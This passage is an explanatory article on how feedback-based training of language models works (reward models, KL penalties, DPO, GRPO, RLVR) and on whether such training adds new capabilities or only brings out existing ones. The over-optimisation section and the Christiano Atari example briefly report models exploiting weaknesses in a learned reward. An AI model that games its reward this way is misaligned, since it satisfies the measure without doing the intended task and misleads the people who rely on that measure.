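# What feedback-based training can add to a language model's capabilities and values

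## How a feedback loop trains a language model

Feedback-based training methods change a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to the same request, a judge marks some as better than others, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely. The judge may be a person, another model or an automatic check such as software tests. Leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The inputs to each step determine whether the process can give a model new abilities or values, or mostly brings out ones it already had.

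### Before the loop

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a passage gives the model's probability for the whole passage. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. Pretraining produces a base model.

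A base model has absorbed many facts and skills, but it simply continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of quiz questions look like that. Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book Full Text*, gives a real example. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from that base model, named George W. Bush. The base model went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia, while Tülu 3 gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

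Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but switches the text to example answers written by people or other models, so that the model learns to answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, point out that good examples are expensive to write, that a fixed set of them cannot adapt to new preferences, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed that the imitation objective itself does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to imitate the poor examples as well as the good ones. The feedback loop relies on the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when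 they would struggle to write either.

### One turn of the loop

When people do the judging, the loop starts with a prompt, which is a question or an instruction. The model outputs probabilities and the software picks each token by a weighted draw, so a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different answer. A labeller reads two of these answers, called candidates, and says which is better. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One candidate is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the labeller preferred it. The prompt, the two candidates and the label together form a preference pair. To get more pairs from each reading, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four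 to nine candidates at once, which yields six to thirty-six pairs per prompt.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a stand-in. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, replaced by a layer that produces a single number. To turn pairwise labels into numbers, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a labeller prefers the first is

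$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of three gives about 95 per cent.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the labeller chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the answer with score 2, and 1.31 if the labeller picked the other, so choices that the model rated improbable change the scores most. Pairwise labels carry no information about absolute quality, because two dreadful answers to one prompt can have the same gap in score as two excellent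 answers to another. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by hand, and set it at the average score of their labellers' own demonstrations.

The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored lower. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. The reward model gives a single score to the finished answer, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it.

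Pushed without restraint, this process finds answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called over-optimisation. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those answers of $\log\left(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$. If the model is ten times as likely as its frozen copy to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is about $2.3\beta$. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the answers,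 when the model might otherwise settle on one high-scoring formula, and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution, which is worth a moment because it shows what the loop does in the ideal case:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In theory, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. If two answers start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, they end up in a ratio of 73 to 27 when $\beta$ is 1 and 88 to 12 when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the second answer almost disappears. An answer that the starting model would write once in a billion tries must score about 21$\beta$ higher than an answer the model nearly always gives to become equally likely. In practice, a training run learns only from answers the model writes during the run, so the one-in-a-billion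 answer will most likely never receive a score.

After enough updates, the model writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Developers then sample new answers from the updated model, collect labels for them, retrain the reward model and repeat the cycle. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the data gathered so far. Ouyang and colleagues described the same cycle, though most of their comparisons came from models that had been fine-tuned only with supervised learning.

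### Direct preference optimisation

The reward model is not strictly necessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the exact solution backwards. If the best model for a given reward is the starting model times a factor, then the reward can be read off from the two models: it equals $\beta \log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly for each preference pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

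$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the other, with bigger steps on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. But the model learns from a fixed set of pairs unless somebody samples and labels new ones.

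### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) applied the loop to Atari games and simulated robots before it was used to train chatbots. The aim was to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. A reward model, fitted to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, then provided the reward for training the agent. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Collecting labels throughout training also stopped the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward. Because the agents began as untrained networks, any skill they ended with came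 from the loop. It is much harder to tell what the loop adds to a language model, which starts with everything it learned in pretraining.

Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to summarising Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points.

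InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, set the pattern for later feedback-based training. About 40 contractors labelled the data, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

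GPT-3 was a base model and the comparison rewarded answering the question, so the result does not show that the small model knew more. At equal size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers had spent an hour each searching for that prompt, so a modest effort at prompting recovered part of the gain with no training. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for another part. Labellers rated the fine-tuned model above the prompted GPT-3, and the model with reinforcement learning above both. The reinforcement learning also made the model worse on several public benchmarks until the team mixed some ordinary pretraining text back in.

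### What a current pipeline looks like

InstructGPT was trained in three consecutive stages. Lambert and fellow researcher Finbarr Timbers trace how recipes changed after that in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, the team sampled several answers per prompt, kept those that a reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on them and then applied DPO. The best models from each round seeded the next. For R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek made reinforcement learning against automatic checks central to training. The team first applied it to a base model without supervised fine-tuning, then used filtered output from the resulting model to begin training the main one. According to Timbers, most leading recipes no longer use DPO.

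In 2026 many developers switched to training specialist models and merging them into one. DeepSeek's V4 pipeline gives each specialist supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field. A single student model then writes its own answers, and at every token training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, provides a target for each token, whereas a reward model gives one number for a whole answer. NVIDIA applies it repeatedly in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and long tasks and one for alignment. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, instead merged their specialists by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the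 specialists' output.

The scale of training has changed even more than the method. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining its base model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that training after pretraining used 5 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power at the start of 2024 and 55 per cent at the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 per cent to 7 (shown in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Results from the small feedback loops of 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the large ones.

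### Who or what supplies the label

Feedback-based training has three names, depending on the source of the judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, and a reward model that has learned to predict their choices scores outputs in their place during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model does the labelling, usually under written instructions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known early case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term the Tülu 3 project coined in 2024, an automatic check supplies the score, for instance by comparing the final line of a calculation with a known answer or by running a program against tests.

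The optimisation can be much the same in RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR, and one pipeline often uses more than one of them. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek's V4 pipeline uses rules and test cases. For other tasks, the model being trained replaces the usual reward model by scoring answers against a written rubric, and it gets reinforcement learning on its judging as well as its writing. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations. By the definitions above, this is RLAIF built on a little RLHF. People may still contribute to the rubric, just as somebody has to choose the tests in RLVR.

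### Where outside information can enter

Anything a feedback loop adds to a model can come from four sources. The base model is by far the largest, and it contains whatever the network learned from trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations adds to this before the first comparison.

Training prompts show what people want a model to do. Of the 33,207 training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, 26,584 came from OpenAI's customers. The choice of prompts also determines which of a model's skills the feedback loop exercises.

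Candidates bring in nothing new when the model writes them all without outside help, but they often include material from other sources. Stiennon and colleagues put human-written summaries among the candidates, so their labellers sometimes compared the model's summary with a person's. A model that learns by searching the web or working in a terminal, as Beam's specialist for long tasks does, takes in search results and error messages from outside the model partway through an answer.

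Labels carry the least information of any channel in the feedback loop, at least when people supply them. A strict ranking of nine candidates carries at most 18.5 bits, so if every prompt in InstructGPT's ranking data had had nine candidates, all the rankings would fit in about 77 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of roughly 13,000 words. An automatic check that returns pass or fail gives at most one bit per attempt, but developers can run a great many attempts. A Microsoft AI chart that Lambert reproduces covers a million of them from one day of a production run.

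## What it means for training to add something

Because labels carry so little information, some researchers doubt that a feedback loop can do more than bring out what a base model already contains. Testing that view requires defining "already contains", since a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text.

### Eliciting, sharpening and extending

Training *elicits* an ability when the trained model shows it readily and the starting model could already show it with the right prompt or enough attempts. Training *sharpens* a model when it moves probability towards the better answers among those the model already gives. Sharpening is one way of eliciting an ability, and another is getting a base model to treat a question as something to answer. Training *extends* a model when it leads to answers that the starting model would not reach in any practical number of attempts.

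In hard cases, whether training extended a model or only sharpened it depends on how many attempts count as practical. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and after training it succeeds every time. The base model has a 0.0016 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 0.8 per cent chance in 8,192. The chance reaches 95 per cent only at three million attempts, which would take 30 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. A company might pay for that to settle a famous open problem whose solution a computer can check, and by that standard the training only sharpened the model. Nobody would pay that much to solve a homework exercise, so by an ordinary standard the training extended the model. If somebody finds a hint that makes the base model succeed one time in three, the training elicited an ability that was already easy to bring out.

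Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce with a finite amount of sampling and search. They say that training creates a capability only if it changes that set. Some behaviours turn up in ordinary sampling. Others are rare but appear in full if someone draws enough samples, and training that makes these common is sharpening, even when a benchmark score rises a lot. Still others require the model to get through a string of unlikely intermediate steps. Reaching them takes a change in how the model produces its attempts, such as a search that keeps several partial solutions going or a reward for useful intermediate steps.

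Sampling alone cannot show that an ability was absent. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash* that a model failing 8,192 times in a row could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a success rate as high as 0.037 per cent, or about one in 2,700. A test of that size cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million, or either rate from zero.

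It may be more informative to measure how much a model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. Their measure adds up how badly the model predicts each new training label before learning from it, then subtracts the error that the finished model would make on the same number of fresh examples:

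$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error. If two models start by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, their loss is one bit per question. If one is always right after 20 examples and the other after 800, they score about 20 and 800 bits. The faster model probably had the ability already, and training only had to specify the task. The measure assumes a fixed set of correct labels, so it applies to feedback loops only by analogy.

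### Why the ideal result is a reweighting

For a single prompt, the standard objective with its KL penalty written out as a sum over answers is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Imagine moving a sliver of probability onto the answer $y$. The objective changes at the rate

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta$$

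At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To confirm that this is the maximum, write the reward as $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$ and put it back into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

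$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no other distribution does as well as $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

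Here is the formula at work on a prompt with three possible answers, with $\beta$ set to 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Factor $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.732 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 403.4 | 0.403 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 2.035, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the best answer rises from one in a thousand to one in five, and the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.95. A fourth answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero however high its reward, because zero times any factor is zero.

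Small changes in $\beta$ make a big difference. Answer A starts out 900 times as likely as C, and the logarithm of 900 is 6.8, so C becomes more likely than A when $\beta$ falls below 3/6.8, or 0.44. At 0.4, C already has 46 per cent of the probability. An ability can therefore seem new when training has only changed the probabilities of answers the model could already give. With no penalty, C would get all the probability, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse onto the top-scoring answers would happen even with a perfect reward.

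A real training run can reward answer C only after the model produces it. If the model writes a group of 16 answers to the prompt, the chance that C is among them is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6 per cent. The other 98.4 per cent of groups contain only A and B. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against the average of its group, so a typical group would push the model towards B. About 18 per cent of groups would consist entirely of A, and the model would learn nothing from them. In RLVR, the same problem arises when every answer in the group is wrong and there is no gradient to follow, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a critical failure.

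The run may then settle on B permanently. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that something like this happens in a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. If the base model is likely enough to choose the correct step, training reinforces that step. If not, training can get stuck reinforcing a flawed chain of steps that reaches the right final answer some of the time.

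*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate the objective. Work by Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference. With a pass-or-fail reward, the exact formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the trained model can never do worse than the starting model, however many attempts each gets. Yet in their experiments, some trained models solved fewer problems than their starting models when both had thousands of attempts, which means their training did not match the ideal reweighting.

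### The argument that loops only elicit

The case against feedback training as a source of new abilities has three premises:

1. The model writes all the candidates itself.
2. Labels only rank the candidates and never supply a better one.
3. The optimum only changes how often the model gives each answer that it could already give.

If so, nothing new enters, and the loop can only elicit.

Versions of this view have been influential. The 2023 paper LIMA proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. Lambert's *RLHF Book* sets out an "elicitation theory of post-training", comparing the base model to the chassis of a racing car that a team spends the season tuning. Lambert cites a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid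 only the later stages of training. This shows that a lot of ability can lie unused in a base model, though it doesn't show the limit of that ability. Lambert now thinks the theory will hold only for light training recipes and no longer fits frontier models.

The candidate answers often come from outside the model being trained. In Liu and colleagues' example about South Africa's president, an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, wrote the losing answer and GPT-4 wrote the winning one, which named Cyril Ramaphosa. A third model trained on that pair with DPO would become more likely to name Ramaphosa, whether or not it had ever done so before. Training on the pair gives the model knowledge from GPT-4, much as training on a demonstration would. Search results and other tool output also come from outside the model.

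Labels only rank answers, but picking out a rare success is valuable when nobody could have written it on request. The contrast between two weak answers can also point towards a better one that neither contains.

The reweighting claim is mathematically correct but much weaker than it sounds. A language model's output layer never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite answer is possible in principle (though sampling software can be set to remove the least likely tokens). This is also true of a network with random parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a network would write a particular 100-token proof with a probability of about $10^{-500}$. If that counts as already having the proof, then pretraining adds nothing either, since it too only changes the probabilities of possible texts. For the same reason, Li and Liu reject non-zero probability as a test.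 In practice, $10^{-500}$ is no different from zero, so training that raises an answer's probability from $10^{-500}$ to one in ten clearly adds something.

The derivation also assumes that training can set the probabilities for one prompt without changing those for any other, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose the problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts takes six steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. A run that samples 16 answers to this problem will almost certainly never produce a correct one. But on problems that need only one of these steps, 16 samples will include a correct answer 81 per cent of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on these easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 99 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem 94 per cent of the time without ever having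 received a reward for it. Training would then have extended what the model can do within any ordinary sampling budget, even though it only sharpened steps the model could already sometimes get right.

Real skills are harder to separate from one another. Practice on one problem isn't guaranteed to help with the next, but it sometimes does. Lambert's *RLHF Book* notes that base models trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learn to write out their reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

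Repeated rounds weaken the argument further. If developers take the trained model as the new starting point and apply the same rewards to the three answers again, C goes from 20 to 96 per cent. A single round with $\beta$ at 0.25 gives exactly the same result, so the formula gives no reason to expect anything extra from the second round. In practice, though, the second round starts from a model that tries different answers. A set of 16 samples includes C 1.6 per cent of the time before the first round and 97 per cent of the time after it. Answers close to C, which the base model would have written once in a billion attempts, may by then be common enough to sample and judge. ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, periodically resets the reference model for a similar reason, to keep the model exploring. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained with ProRL solved a few new problems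 but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so resets make it possible, but not likely, that training will extend what a model can do.

Together, these points defeat the general argument but not a narrower version of it. In a single short run where the model writes every candidate, has no tools and stays close to its starting point, it is natural to expect training to elicit what the model already has rather than add something new.

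### How much information a label carries

One comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, like the result of a fair coin toss. The average information in an outcome that occurs with probability $p$ and otherwise does not is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which equals one bit when $p$ is 0.5 and falls away on either side. An essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *bits per sample*, uses this to compare a pass-or-fail check with being shown the right answer, which is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a model succeeds half the time, each is worth one bit. At one success in a thousand attempts, a check gives 0.011 bits on average and the right answer gives 10. At one in a million, the figures are 0.00002 and 20. This would explain why feedback training so often looks like elicitation: where the base model hardly ever succeeds, the loop has almost nothing to learn from.

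Longer answers widen the information gap between written demonstrations and pass-or-fail feedback. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token of pretraining text gives a model up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. At 3 bits per token, a written demonstration of 200 tokens carries about 600 bits. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit, and an agent working on a long task may write a million.

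In *LoRA Without Regret*, the developer Thinking Machines applied the same count to whole training runs. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. To test whether the results of such training fit into a small space, the company froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only an add-on with 3 million parameters. It used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The add-on did as well as retraining the entire model. This result is consistent with the count but doesn't confirm it, because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits.

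Donoway and colleagues object that one label can resolve much more than one bit of uncertainty. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label would identify the rule and remove ten bits of uncertainty. The one-bit limit still holds for the average gain, which is only about 0.01 bits here because the label is "yes" in just one of 1,024 cases.

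A more serious problem with counting bits is that some bits are more useful than others. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, according to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A count of bits would suggest the opposite, since fine-tuning gives the model a target at every token. The essay argues that most of the information in a text concerns incidental wording, whereas a reward concerns only success. On this account, a few bits about success can greatly improve a strong base model but could never teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore often first train the model on text that resembles the target task, a stage called "mid-training", so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

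The number of bits in the feedback firmly limits how much a model can learn from it about facts the model cannot work out for itself. Practice cannot reveal a stranger's phone number, for example, so that information has to come from text, tools or labels. The preferences of a particular group of people are partly information of this kind. Labels can still teach a model much about them, because a base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about tact, brevity and candour, and choosing among things it has learned takes few bits. The number of bits does not set the same limit on abilities that a model can reach by working out the consequences of what it already has.

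### The comparison with AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, is the best-known example of ability gained in this way. It learned chess, shogi and Go from random play, with no human games to copy, and beat the strongest existing programs. It generated every move it learned from. The only outside information was the rules and the result of each game, which carries at most 1.6 bits (win, draw or loss). The rules already determine which moves win, and training is a way to discover them. Training can therefore produce a great deal of new skill even when the model generates all its own candidates and the outcomes only rank them.

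The comparison carries over best to mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can take the place of a game's rules. Even there, language models have a harder start. Two random players are equally bad, so some of their games have a winner, and as a player improves, so does its opponent. *bits per sample* points out that this keeps the chance of winning near 50 per cent, where each result is most informative. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the solver is weak. An untrained language model would need about 100,000 guesses to find the single word that completes "The sky is", and it would never find a proof by chance. Pretraining must first make the model good enough to solve some problems. Developers can then partly imitate self-play by choosing problems of the right difficulty.

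AlphaZero also learned from more than wins and losses. Before each move it searched through hundreds of possible continuations, and training made the network more likely to choose the moves that the search ranked highly. The search played better than the network alone and provided a detailed target for every move. The usual training loop for language models has no such search and gives one score to a whole answer. In Li and Liu's terms, the search was AlphaZero's built-in way of crossing barriers.

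Most of what people ask of a chatbot can't be judged by exact rules, so a reward model can only estimate whether advice is kind or an essay is clear. In chess, a program can use the rules to check without error whether a king is in checkmate.

Game-playing agents were narrow. According to Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI, DeepMind had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, and training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Language models get their breadth from pretraining. Ord expects that heavy reinforcement learning will deepen the skills developers choose to train and do much less for the rest, so tests on those chosen skills may overstate what the training has added.

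## Whether training on its own attempts lets a model solve new problems

The earliest evidence on whether feedback training adds ability came from ordinary test scores. Later experiments gave models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, and a few examined the models' internals to see what had changed.

### Test scores before and after RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic's models before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks, including general knowledge, school science and sentence completion. Small models became less capable, which was the usual worry in 2022 about training models to be helpful and harmless. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained a few worked examples.

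The larger models' advantage from RLHF disappeared once the versions without RLHF were given worked examples. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so RLHF had probably taught the larger models to recognise the task rather than how to solve it. Models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on code also wrote better programs after RLHF on ordinary conversation, which Bai and colleagues likewise attribute to better instruction following.

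OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7 per cent for the base model and 74.0 per cent for the RLHF version. Scores on individual exams changed much more. They rose from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent on a chemistry olympiad exam and from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent on the quantitative part of the GRE, but fell from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent on SAT mathematics. Some of this is noise, since a difference of four answers on a forty-question exam changes the score by ten points.

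These results suggest that early RLHF left models' knowledge roughly unchanged. They provide little evidence about what feedback training could do if it were designed to improve ability, because the labellers were mostly judging conversations, and training that never rewards harder chemistry is unlikely to teach it.

### A cleaner test

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards ability directly and largely removes judging errors. If a model trained on human preferences fails to improve at mathematics, the labellers may have been unable to tell good proofs from bad ones. Automatic checks rarely have this problem, so the main remaining limit is the range of answers the model can write.

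Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out how hard that limit is under GRPO. Each attempt $i$ in a group receives a weight, its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so a single rare success has a large effect on the model. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, which is why a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

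To find out whether training has moved this limit, researchers give the model many tries. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy figure, so the usual method draws a larger number $n$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and works out how often a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ would contain a success:

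$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, a problem scores 3 per cent at $k=1$, 44 per cent at $k=16$ and 100 per cent at $k=64$. Researchers average this score over all problems and plot it against $k$.

A made-up case shows how the curves of two models can cross. Suppose the starting model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90 per cent chance on six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 per cent on average and the starting model 5 per cent. With 18 attempts, each model solves about 60 per cent at least once. With 64, the starting model reaches 96 per cent and the trained model is still at 60.

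A crossing like this shows that training has put some problems out of reach at that number of attempts, but not that the starting model understood them. Answers in the AIME, an American competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get 64 per cent of them within 1,024 tries. Models don't guess at random, but when $k$ is large, a model that varies its answers more is more likely to hit the right one, even through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also considers whether the written reasoning is correct, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

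Nor can a curve say anything about attempts beyond its right-hand edge. Two curves that meet at $k=256$ might separate again at a million.

### Base models catch up

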